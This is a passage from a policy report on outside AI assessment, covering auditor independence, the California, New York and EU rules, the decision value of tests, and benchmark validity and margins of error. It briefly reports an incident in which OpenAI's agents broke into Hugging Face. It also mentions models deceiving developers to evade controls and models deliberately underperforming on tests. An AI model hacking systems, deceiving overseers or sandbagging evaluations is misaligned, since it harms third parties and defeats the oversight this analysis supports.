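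The dates are also late given how fast AI is progressing. SB 813's deadline for choosing IVOs is nearly 16 months after its signing. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, the range in the study that the UN panel cites, it will grow roughly five- to fifteen-fold in that time. The registry comes a year after the deadline. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, told CIO Dive that she saw the laws as a first step towards a more complex system with more required audits. OpenAI called them a step in the right direction but said it would prefer federal requirements.

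Illinois legislators went further in May 2026 by passing SB 315, which would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to undergo an independent audit every year. The auditor would get all the material it reasonably needed and would report on compliance, internal controls and its own conflicts of interest. The developer would publish a summary. Governor J. B. Pritzker had signalled by July that he would sign the bill, which OpenAI and Anthropic supported. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill that two members of Congress released in June, would require an audit twice a year by a federally licensed assessor.

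### A White House pledge without a definition

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team should check that the controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls, and a committee of independent board members should oversee all of this.

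Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no new legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

On 3 December, officials and the six companies agreed on deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for the controls and "will aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Stan (2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

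Companies may hire auditors a month before they have the standards the auditors will judge them against. An auditor hired that early might help write those standards, and would then be checking its own work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns about this kind of conflict and notes that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor or what independence requires. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different assessments. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules on qualifications could bring it business. Still, the accord does leave each company to decide what counts as an independent assessor.

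### Who counts as independent in the EU?

The European Commission is trying to define a qualified evaluator more precisely. Under the AI Act and an accompanying code of practice, the EU expects developers to use outside evaluation as part of handling systemic risks. On 15 July 2026, the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for judging evaluators. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published that October, describes a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators should know both the domain, such as biology or cybersecurity, and how to test AI models. They should be free from the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence".

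Financial influence is the hardest of these to rule out. A rule against any payment from a developer would exclude nearly every commercial assessor, while a rule against ownership alone could admit an assessor that earned most of its income from one developer. Participants suggested changes to the criteria for financial and managerial independence, and the AI Office says its views may still change. A score has some advantage over pass or fail because it can reflect the difference between a small fee and heavy dependence, but someone still has to choose the score below which an evaluator's work no longer counts.

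### Will a developer get the report it pays for?

An assessor that wants repeat work from a developer has a reason not to upset it. Developers can look for the most lenient firm, so strict firms may lose business even if nobody asks for a false result. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that the problem is worse for AI because many assessors are small. One large client could provide much of their income.

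Evidence on auditor independence comes from outside AI. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to one group of plants, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Under the usual system, auditors reported many plants as just inside the legal limit when they were above it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to make such false reports, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

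The study supports the objection, but its lessons do not fully apply to AI. A second technician can measure a chimney again and find out whether the first one lied, but if two evaluators disagree about whether a model could replace a world-leading biologist, there may be no measurement that settles it. Assigning evaluators at random would remove an incentive to please the developer, but it would not make the judgement easier. The economists also changed several things at once, so their main result does not show how much each change contributed.

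Assessors can also produce a favourable report without saying anything false. Desai gives the example of a firm that agrees to a narrow scope, tests what it promised to test, and finds no problem. Customers may then take the report as an endorsement of the whole system. Audits required by law can also miss problems that the law doesn't cover. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026).

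An assessor also has reasons to be strict. Its reports are worth little if regulators and customers expect it to approve everything, and a developer may want to know about a weakness before attackers find it. Both reasons are stronger when people discover an assessor's mistakes quickly. When the risks are rare and catastrophic, a lenient assessor's mistake could go unnoticed for years.

### Ways to make assessors more independent

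Accreditation would let a public body check assessors' skills and remove those who behave badly. California is building a form of it, and interface, a European think tank, wants the EU AI Office to accredit evaluators. Accreditation would help with incompetence and open misconduct, but a developer could still pick the most agreeable accredited assessor. There must also be enough competent people to accredit. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* identifies problems with quality, skills and access to information in the country's assurance market. According to an estimate cited by interface, the global market could reach $276 billion a year by 2030, which gives firms a large commercial interest in new audit requirements.

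In 2025, Bommasani's group called for disclosure of payment and test conditions, which would help readers judge an assessment. Assessors can also state what they left out. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, summarised in the California committee's analysis, goes further by giving an evaluator the unredacted version of a developer's latest risk report and access to its most capable models. The evaluator would publish a review saying whether it disagreed with the report's main claims. It would also judge whether the developer had removed anything important from the public version. It would have to protect trade secrets and national security information, but could otherwise publish criticism of the developer. Readers would then at least have an outsider's view of the evidence the developer had withheld.

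Disclosure still leaves developers paying their auditors, so some proposals change who pays. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, finance them through industry fees and assign them to audits neutrally. Developers would no longer choose their auditors, so an auditor could not lose its next contract by displeasing its last client. This resembles the Gujarat experiment more closely than any arrangement governments adopted in 2026 does. Anthropic's proposal also suggests government money or pooled funding for evaluators.

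The clearinghouse's weak point is that paying its fees would be voluntary, so the most careful developers might join while those most in need of scrutiny stayed out, unless a law or large customers demanded audits from everyone. The Federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for federal agencies to act as independent experts, and partly for this reason it wants private auditors to do the technical work under federal oversight. But whoever runs the clearinghouse could also face political pressure. Congress would need to protect decisions about accrediting and assigning assessors, or a government could favour the ones it liked.

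Assessors also need access, which money and assignment do not provide. The Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* finds that assessors often struggle to get access to the systems, components and documents they need, and that demand for independent assurance is low relative to its value. Accrediting assessors who have few clients and little access would lead to little actual assessment.

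The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) sets eight conditions for outside assessment to be effective. Beyond payment, it warns that a badly designed system could miss the main ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. It adds that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend, and that experts agree little on which risks matter most. Better assessors alone can't solve these problems, because even a fully independent assessor can still get a wrong answer from an invalid test.

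*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* rejects the whole approach. It argues that experts disagree too deeply about the risk of human extinction to let companies continue until an evaluator finds a danger, and that developers should have to prove their research is safe before they pursue it. This is mainly a disagreement about what happens when the evidence is unclear, since a law could require outside assessment and still put the burden of proof on the developer. But the criticism does apply to the arrangements of 2026, because neither the White House accord nor SB 813 stops a company from releasing a model if an assessor is unsure whether it is safe.

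### Testing without permission

Researchers who test a public model on their own initiative avoid the payment problem, because the developer neither chose nor hired them. But they have less legal protection than an assessor with a contract, and they risk the bans and lawsuits that concerned Bommasani's group. California's new laws do little to help. SB 813 defines an AI auditor as someone who conducts an audit on behalf of a third party, and it offers nothing to a researcher who works only for a university.

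In 2024 Shayne Longpre, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and colleagues proposed a safe harbour to protect such work. Companies would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the usual rules for reporting security flaws, and not to suspend their accounts. A university or another outside body could decide who qualifies for access, to keep companies from favouring friendly researchers.

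A company offering a safe harbour has to distinguish researchers from attackers, who may type exactly the same request. If researchers register in advance, the company can tell them apart, but it also learns who is testing its model and could treat them differently from ordinary users. The company's promise also would not bind prosecutors. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. That is a policy rather than a law, and it may not cover research on biased answers or dangerous medical advice, which are not security flaws in the usual sense.

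A safe harbour also does not give researchers access to models that a company uses only internally. To assess those, outsiders still need an invitation from the company or a government with the power to demand access. Open-weight models are the easiest to assess, because researchers can run them on their own computers without an account that a company could close.

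## How does a test result become a decision?

A test result changes nothing about an AI model until someone with authority over it acts on the result. That could be the company that built the model, a regulator, an agency deciding what to buy, or a legislator who has read about the result in the news. They differ in how fast they can act, what they can require, and whether anyone can make them act.

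### Company commitments

Companies make the fastest decisions. Their safety frameworks consist largely of if-then commitments: if a model reaches a dangerous capability level, the company will apply stated safeguards, or stop work until it can. OpenAI took about a month to go from restricting internal work on Astra to releasing it broadly under stronger safeguards, which is faster than any legislature could have acted.

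The condition under which a company promises to add safeguards determines who is worse off when a test is inconclusive. If the company promises them only once tests show that a model is dangerous, an inconclusive test leaves the public exposed, but if it promises them unless tests rule out the danger, the company has to spend money instead. Several companies followed the second rule in 2025, when they added safeguards against biological misuse to models because tests could not rule out the danger.

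These commitments are weak because the same company writes the rule, runs the test, judges the result and can change the rule. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Until 2026, outsiders in the United States could do little about a broken commitment except complain. California can now fine a large developer that does not follow its own framework.

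The developer can still rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The public may therefore learn of a weaker rule only after the company has begun to use it. The fine also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because violations are harder to prove.

### Legal duties to test and report

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Most of its duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before.

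The law concerns catastrophic risk, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The definition also includes a version of marginal risk, because it excludes information that people can already find in a similar form elsewhere. Other general-purpose AI models don't count as "elsewhere", so a developer can't excuse its model on the grounds that a rival's model provides the same information.

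A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests whether its models reach them, and applies safeguards based on the results. The state does not set the thresholds. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how far third-party evaluators were involved. It does not have to publish scores or say how much time and elicitation went into the tests. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, it sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

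No test result can block a release under SB 53. The state can penalise a developer for failing to publish, making misleading statements, not reporting an incident, or not following its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, argues that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026) is more positive, describing the law as a way out of the evidence dilemma because it leaves companies to manage the risks while producing evidence that the government can check. ARI's argument about enforcement is stronger, because SB 53 doesn't require outside audits or let the Office of Emergency Services run its own tests. *Trust but Verify* itself says that California needs to strengthen its evaluation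 ecosystem and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

California said that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour. A serious warning that hurts nobody can therefore fall outside the law, although such warnings are the most useful evidence for preventing a disaster.

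New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and its replacement in March 2026. According to Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), the first version required independent audits and safeguards against unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops both requirements and closely follows California's definitions.

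New York goes further than California in supervising developers. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the system, and large developers will pay its costs. These developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement that identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts. The office can also write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, so it could ask for more detail about tests without a new law.

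The EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk to evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still meet the duties and show in some other way that it does.

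The code requires more measurement than either state law does. Signatories must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do. They then run evaluations, estimate the risk, allow a safety margin, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they may not release the model. Independent outside evaluators must usually take part. Signatories report the results to the Commission's AI Office and publish a summary only if doing so helps to assess or reduce the risks.

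| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^25 operations, unless the company shows that the model poses no systemic risk |
| Who chooses the danger thresholds | The company | The company | The company, but they must be measurable |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
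| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |

A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million in the EU, but at most $1 million for a single violation in California. The Commission can also respond to a bad test result by restricting the model or ordering the company to withdraw it from the EU market, which officials cannot do under either state law.

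Other states have added or proposed outside checks. Illinois governor J. B. Pritzker signed SB 315, which requires annual audits, on 6 July 2026. By August, both chambers of the Massachusetts legislature had passed economic development legislation that would require annual audits and, according to Steptoe, an outside evaluation of the models themselves within 30 days of each published risk assessment. The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would have a third party check every year whether a developer had followed its framework and report where the framework was too unclear to check. Developers would then have less reason to make vague promises.

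The federal government could override much of this. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they considered too burdensome, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the draft Great American AI Act would suspend state laws on AI model development for three years, but nobody has formally introduced it in Congress.

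### Computing power as a stand-in for ability

These laws all decide which companies they cover by the number of operations, or individual calculations, used to train a model, rather than by a test score. This is partly for a practical reason: a law that requires testing has to identify which models to test before anyone has the results. Before training begins, a developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use, but it can't find out what the model can do until afterwards.

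SB 53 lists the qualities that California wants in a definition of a frontier model. Developers should be able to tell early whether the law will cover them, the answer should be simple to work out, and outsiders should be able to verify it. Computing power meets the first two criteria well but the third less well, because outsiders can often only estimate how much a developer used. The law's computing threshold also spares small companies, since training models on this scale takes hundreds of millions of dollars, according to a statement in the California Legislature's analysis of the bill.

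The main objection is that the link between computing power and ability keeps changing, so over time a fixed threshold can miss some dangerous models and cover too many harmless ones. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A developer that needs 3 × 10^26 operations today would need 10^26 next year and about 3.3 × 10^25 the year after. Its model would then fall outside both state laws while being just as dangerous, though it would stay above the EU's lower threshold for one more year. Meanwhile, computing gets cheaper, so more companies can cross a fixed threshold with models that are well behind the best.

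Bengio and colleagues also found that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training. SB 53 counts the operations used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not those a finished model uses to work through a problem. The law also misses specialised models, because it covers only models with broad training data and general uses. A tool trained solely on genetic data would fall outside it, however much computing power was used to train the tool.

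Under the revenue test, a start-up with little revenue would not need a safety framework, even if it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. It would still have to report incidents and publish basic information about the model. But the penalty clauses in both state laws apply only to large developers, so they provide no fine if the start-up ignores these duties.

These are good reasons not to treat computing power as a measure of danger, but weaker reasons to stop using it to decide who has to run tests. Missing a dangerous model is a more serious error than testing a harmless one, and avoiding that error requires regular updates to the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. Only the legislature can make those changes, although the earlier analysis of the bill said the attorney general would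 be able to adjust its scope.

### Designation, purchasing and public argument

The European Commission can also designate a model below the EU's computing threshold as posing systemic risk, based on other evidence including benchmark results and the number of users. A panel of independent scientists can alert it to candidates. Once a model is designated, its developer has the same duties, and faces the same fines, as the developer of a model above the threshold. Test results can therefore directly change a developer's legal duties, but only if someone has tested the model. In the United States, the National Security Agency designates models because of their hacking ability.

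Government agencies can also act on test results as buyers. *The Law of Evaluation* (2026), by Daniel Ho, Olivia Martin and Joyce Kasing Tagal of Stanford University, describes how this works in the United States. White House guidance from April 2025 requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI systems in realistic conditions before using them, and to keep monitoring them afterwards. Agencies must also make sure their contracts do not prevent such tests. Older purchasing rules let an agency demand a trial version of a new product before committing to a full order.

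A buyer without such rules can easily give up the right to test. Ho and colleagues describe a prominent law school that nearly signed an AI product licence that prohibited any "test or review" of the product. The school got the clause removed in last-minute negotiations.

An agency can enforce a purchasing rule through the contract, by rejecting a system or demanding corrections. However, the AI-specific requirements are in executive guidance rather than a statute, so each new administration can rewrite them. Agencies also tend to test for problems that affect their own work. A benefits agency needs to know whether a system handles claims correctly, and has little reason to check whether the same model could help someone attack a power grid.

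Test results can also influence decisions through public argument, though nobody has to respond. IBM changed its facial recognition system after the Gender Shades audit even though no rule required it to. After the Hugging Face break-in, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, argued that Governor Newsom had been wrong to veto SB 1047, Wiener's broader bill from 2024. Public argument can influence decisions that no existing rule covers, but results have more influence when they are easy to understand and arrive at the right political moment. It also depends on disclosure. California will publish its incident reports only in anonymous, combined form, so voters may learn that something went wrong but not which company was responsible.

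### What is a test worth?

A simple calculation can show when a test is useful for a decision. All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that 10% of models of a certain kind are dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of the dangerous models and clears 80% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Positive result | Negative result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
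| Safe | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

A model that tests positive has a 33% chance of being dangerous (90 out of 270). Most models that test positive are safe because safe models are so much more common. A negative result lowers the chance to 1.4% (10 out of 730).

Now suppose that a dangerous model causes a loss of 100 if left unrestricted, and that restricting any model causes a loss of 5 but completely prevents the loss of 100. Restricting a model is then worthwhile if its chance of being dangerous is above 5%, because leaving it unrestricted would cause an expected loss of more than 5. Without a test, each model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, so the best policy is to restrict every model, for a loss of 5 each. Leaving every model unrestricted would cause an average loss of 10 each.

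Following the test costs less than restricting every model or restricting none. The 27% of models that test positive cost 5 each to restrict, or 1.35 per model tested. The dangerous models that the test misses are 1% of all models and cause a loss of 100 each, which adds 1.00. The total is 2.35 per model, compared with 5 for restricting every model, so the test is worth 5 − 2.35 = 2.65 per model. If running the test costs more than that, restricting every model is cheaper.

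The test has this value only because a negative result changes the decision. If half of all models were dangerous, a negative result would still leave an 11% chance of danger, and restricting the model would still be right. If only 1% were dangerous, a positive result would raise the chance to just 4.3%, and leaving the model unrestricted would be right. In both cases the test is accurate but has no value for this decision because neither result would change it. With these error rates and costs, the test is useful only if between about 1.2% and 30% of models are dangerous.

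The cost of the restriction matters in the same way, since the test affects the decision only if restricting a model costs between about 1.4 and 33. This is why the response should be decided before the test. After a positive result, a company that wants to release its model could argue that a restriction would really cost 40, so a 33% chance of danger would not justify it. After a negative result, a critic of the company could argue that a restriction would cost only 1, so even a 1.4% chance of danger would justify it. Either might be right, but people who already know the result have a reason to choose the estimate that suits them. If they agree on the costs beforehand, they also find out whether the test is worth running.

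SB 53 requires developers to describe how they apply safeguards based on test results, but they don't have to say in advance which result would lead to which safeguard. The EU code's measurable tiers come closer to setting that out in advance.

Real decisions are less certain than the example. Few restrictions prevent a loss completely. If a restriction prevented only half the loss, restricting a model would be worthwhile only above a 10% chance of danger. Experts' estimates of the share of models that are dangerous also vary widely. Nobody can properly measure the 90% catch rate for catastrophic abilities, because there are too few known dangerous models to try the test on. Models that deliberately underperform on the test would lower the catch rate.

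### Testing again after the decision

The example also treats testing as a single event, which Ho and colleagues consider a mistake. They argue that evaluation should have a basis in law and continue for as long as people use a system. Benchmarks and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, mostly take place before release and have no control group, so they can show how a system performs on a test but not the effects of its use.

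In one example, a randomised trial tested a generative AI tool for people who process benefits claims in Colorado. Reviewers liked the tool, and results looked better than in the past. But the comparison with a control group did not show the time savings that the trial's designers expected. An agency that relied on user feedback or on a comparison with earlier years could have bought the tool for a benefit it didn't provide.

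The numerical example also supports continued testing. After a negative result, the chance that the model is dangerous is 1.4%, but the model may change after release, as users connect it to new tools or the developer gives it more computing time per answer. If such changes made just 4% of the safe models dangerous, the chance of danger would rise to 5.3%, which is high enough to justify restricting the model even though it had passed its only test.

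A legal basis for testing would make it harder for a company or a new administration to stop when the results become inconvenient. But Ho and colleagues also show that a legal duty is not enough. A 1993 law requires US agencies to set goals and measure their results, and critics found that agencies chose goals they could easily meet. A 2018 law requires agencies to plan evaluations of their work, but the Department of Homeland Security, which reported 26 AI uses affecting people's rights in 2024, did not mention AI in its evaluation plan for 2025. The Treasury, with more than 100,000 staff, had fewer than five people working full-time on evaluation.

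These proposals mainly concern AI systems that agencies and companies already use, where a randomised trial can measure errors, delays and costs. They fit the most severe risks less well, because nobody can run a trial in which half the participants get a model that might help them cause a pandemic. For those risks, decision makers will still have to rely on tests before release and on warnings from smaller incidents.

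A rule can fix the response to each test result in advance and still set when the developer must test again. The bigger problem is that the organizations being judged can choose the measure. Federal agencies set goals they could meet, and SB 53 lets developers set the thresholds by which the state will judge them.

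## How much can a test score support?

A test score often supports a narrower conclusion than people draw from it, even when nobody has picked a convenient measure. A score is usually the share of one set of tasks that a model completed on one occasion. To treat it as a scientific measurement, people need evidence that the test captures the ability they care about (validity) and that repeating it would give a similar result (reliability). They also need a margin of error and a baseline, such as how well a skilled person does on the same tasks.

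Much of this is still unsolved, even for the US government's own testers. Keller and colleagues list open questions about whether tests are valid, how to interpret results, and how to measure AI systems in real use. These include how to tell how much of a test was in the training data, how to combine tests that disagree, how well results from before a release predict what happens afterwards, and how to separate a system's best or worst performance from its average. An agency that buys software to process benefits claims needs to know how often the software fails, while one that worries about attacks needs to know the best a model can do in many tries, because an attacker can discard the failed attempts.

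Weidinger and colleagues set a standard for the whole field. They say a science has theories that yield testable hypotheses, has instruments that give consistent results and also work outside the laboratory, and keeps improving those instruments. Their example is temperature. Early thermometers gave different readings, so scientists had to find a more reliable liquid, and further work on calibration taught them more about temperature itself. AI researchers tend to build benchmarks quickly and expect them to become much less useful within months, which leaves little time to find out what the scores mean.

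### Does the test match the claim?

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford guide for policymakers, suggests asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Some claims are about things people can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, while others are about abstract qualities, such as intelligence or reasoning, that people can only measure indirectly. The more abstract the claim, the more evidence it takes to connect it to a score.

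The guide applies this to GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions. Experts with PhDs answer about 65% of them correctly. Developers have cited high scores as evidence of graduate-level reasoning, but the guide concludes that the scores support only a more modest claim.

| Claim based on a high GPQA score | Does the test support it? | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | Mostly | Guidance on how to interpret the scores |
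| The model can answer graduate-level questions across specialised sciences | Partly | Other fields, such as medicine and engineering, and open-ended questions |
| The model can reason at graduate level in general | Largely not | More kinds of reasoning, comparison with other reasoning tests, and tasks outside science |

These verdicts are based on a checklist of five questions. Does the test cover all the relevant cases? Does it agree with an established standard? Does it measure the intended ability, or something else such as language skill? Do the results hold in other settings? What happens when people act on them? Salaudeen and colleagues call their ratings subjective, and another expert might rate the middle claim more generously.

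Tests of dangerous abilities also need to match the claims they are used to support. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, but the test covered only known flaws, so the score was not enough to place Astra at the Critical level.

Benchmark designers often provide little help with this matching. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmark papers selected from 46,114 papers at leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Only 53.4% presented evidence that the benchmark measured what its designers intended. Most (78.2%) defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of the definitions concerned contested ideas such as harmlessness. About a third compared models with people, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

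The choice of tasks can also distort a result. Some researchers reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics exam with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, because students take it without calculators. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's score on such questions would not predict how it handles larger numbers.

The review covers papers from 2018 to 2024 and leaves out tests that companies developed without formal peer review. It therefore shows that weak validation is common in academic benchmarks, but it doesn't assess the private tests that companies use to make safety decisions. The percentages are also approximate, because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately.

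Another way to check validity is to see whether tests of the same thing agree. If two benchmarks both measure refusal of harmful requests, they should rank models in a similar order. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) checked this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Tests of refusal, bias and unsafe content detection often agreed weakly with other tests of the same concept, and many pairs of rankings were almost unrelated or even negatively correlated. Tests of reasoning agreed with tests of knowledge about as well as they agreed with each other, so the two labels may not describe separate abilities.

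In one analysis, sharing a scoring format had about twice as strong an effect as sharing a concept on how similarly two benchmarks ranked models. Meera Desai and colleagues also examined BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it misreads the passage, and accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. A better score could therefore mean that a model reasons better but is just as biased, yet BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report for new models.

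Safety tests can agree weakly without being bad tests, because an idea such as bias may have several unrelated parts. Ability tests may agree strongly because a general ability raises all their scores together, and the analysis did not remove this effect. But if tests with the same name rank models differently, a law that requires "a bias test" or "a refusal test" lets the developer choose the test whose ranking it prefers.

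### How large is the margin of error?

A valid test can still be too small to measure a model's success rate precisely. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies standard statistical methods from other sciences to AI testing, treating the tasks in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible tasks. If a model completes a share p of n independent tasks, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 60% on 200 tasks, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/200), or 6.8 percentage points, so the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 67%.

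| Number of tasks or attempts | Margin on a score of 60% | Highest plausible success rate if every attempt fails |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 points either way | 5.8% |
| 200 | 6.8 points either way | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.0 points either way | 0.3% |
| 5,000 | 1.4 points either way | 0.06% |

Now suppose a second model scores 66% on a separate set of 200 tasks, 6 points higher than the first. Because both scores are uncertain, the margin of error on the difference is 9.4 points. The second model could be anywhere from 3 points worse to 15 points better, so the test does not establish which model is better, or that the two are equal. Evaluators would need about 1,000 tasks for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 6-point difference.

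The last column of the table matters most for claims that a model can't do something dangerous. If a model fails 50 times out of 50, its true success rate could still be nearly 6%, because a model with that rate would fail all 50 attempts in about one of every 20 such tests. An attacker with 50 independent attempts at that rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers need about 300 consecutive failures to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

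These figures assume separate sets of independent tasks and a single run. Evaluators can compare two models more precisely by giving both the same tasks, because a hard task is then hard for both and luck in choosing tasks partly cancels out. In the example, the models complete 120 and 132 of the 200 tasks. Suppose they got different results on 48 tasks, with the first model alone completing 18 and the second alone completing 30. The margin on the difference would shrink from 9.4 points to just under 7, still slightly wider than the second model's 6-point lead. If they differed on only 32 tasks, split 10 and 22, the margin would be 5.5 points and the lead would be statistically significant. Miller calls using the same tasks a "free" improvement because it requires no extra testing.

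Related tasks make a score less precise. Some reading tests ask many questions about one passage, and some multilingual tests translate one question into several languages. A model that misunderstands the passage may get every question about it wrong. If 200 tasks consist of 40 groups of five, and a model always passes or fails a whole group, the test contains only 40 independent results. The 95% margin of error on a score of 60% then grows from about 7 points to about 15. When Miller corrected for such groups in real tests of Anthropic's models, the standard error grew by 10% on one benchmark and roughly tripled on another.

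A model may also answer the same question differently each time, and repeated runs reduce the uncertainty this adds. In an example of Miller's with tasks spread evenly from very easy to very hard, running each task four times narrows the margin by about 29%. Even unlimited runs would narrow it by only 42%, because the choice of tasks would still be partly luck. An evaluator who counted four runs of 200 tasks as 800 independent results would report a margin of 3.4 points, which is far too small. Repetition also costs money. Weidinger and colleagues report that a single run of HELM, a large set of benchmarks, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees, even though two companies waived theirs, and took 20,000 hours of processor time.

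NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) took this work further by distinguishing a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The margin of error is larger for the wider population because it also reflects which questions the designers happened to pick. In an analysis of 22 models, some pairs differed significantly on the benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population. A company could therefore truthfully announce that its model scored significantly higher on a benchmark without having shown that it is better at similar questions in general. Officials usually care about the wider population, because users and attackers won't limit themselves to the questions in a test.

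NIST also recommends a statistical model that estimates how hard each question is and how consistently AI systems answer it. A group of AI systems averaged about 83% on two kinds of task in one benchmark. They tended to get each question about simple data tables either consistently right or consistently wrong, while their answers to the same logic puzzle varied more between runs. A buyer could learn to avoid the table questions the systems get wrong, but might need to run each logic puzzle several times. The method relies on more assumptions than a simple average, though evaluators can check some of them.

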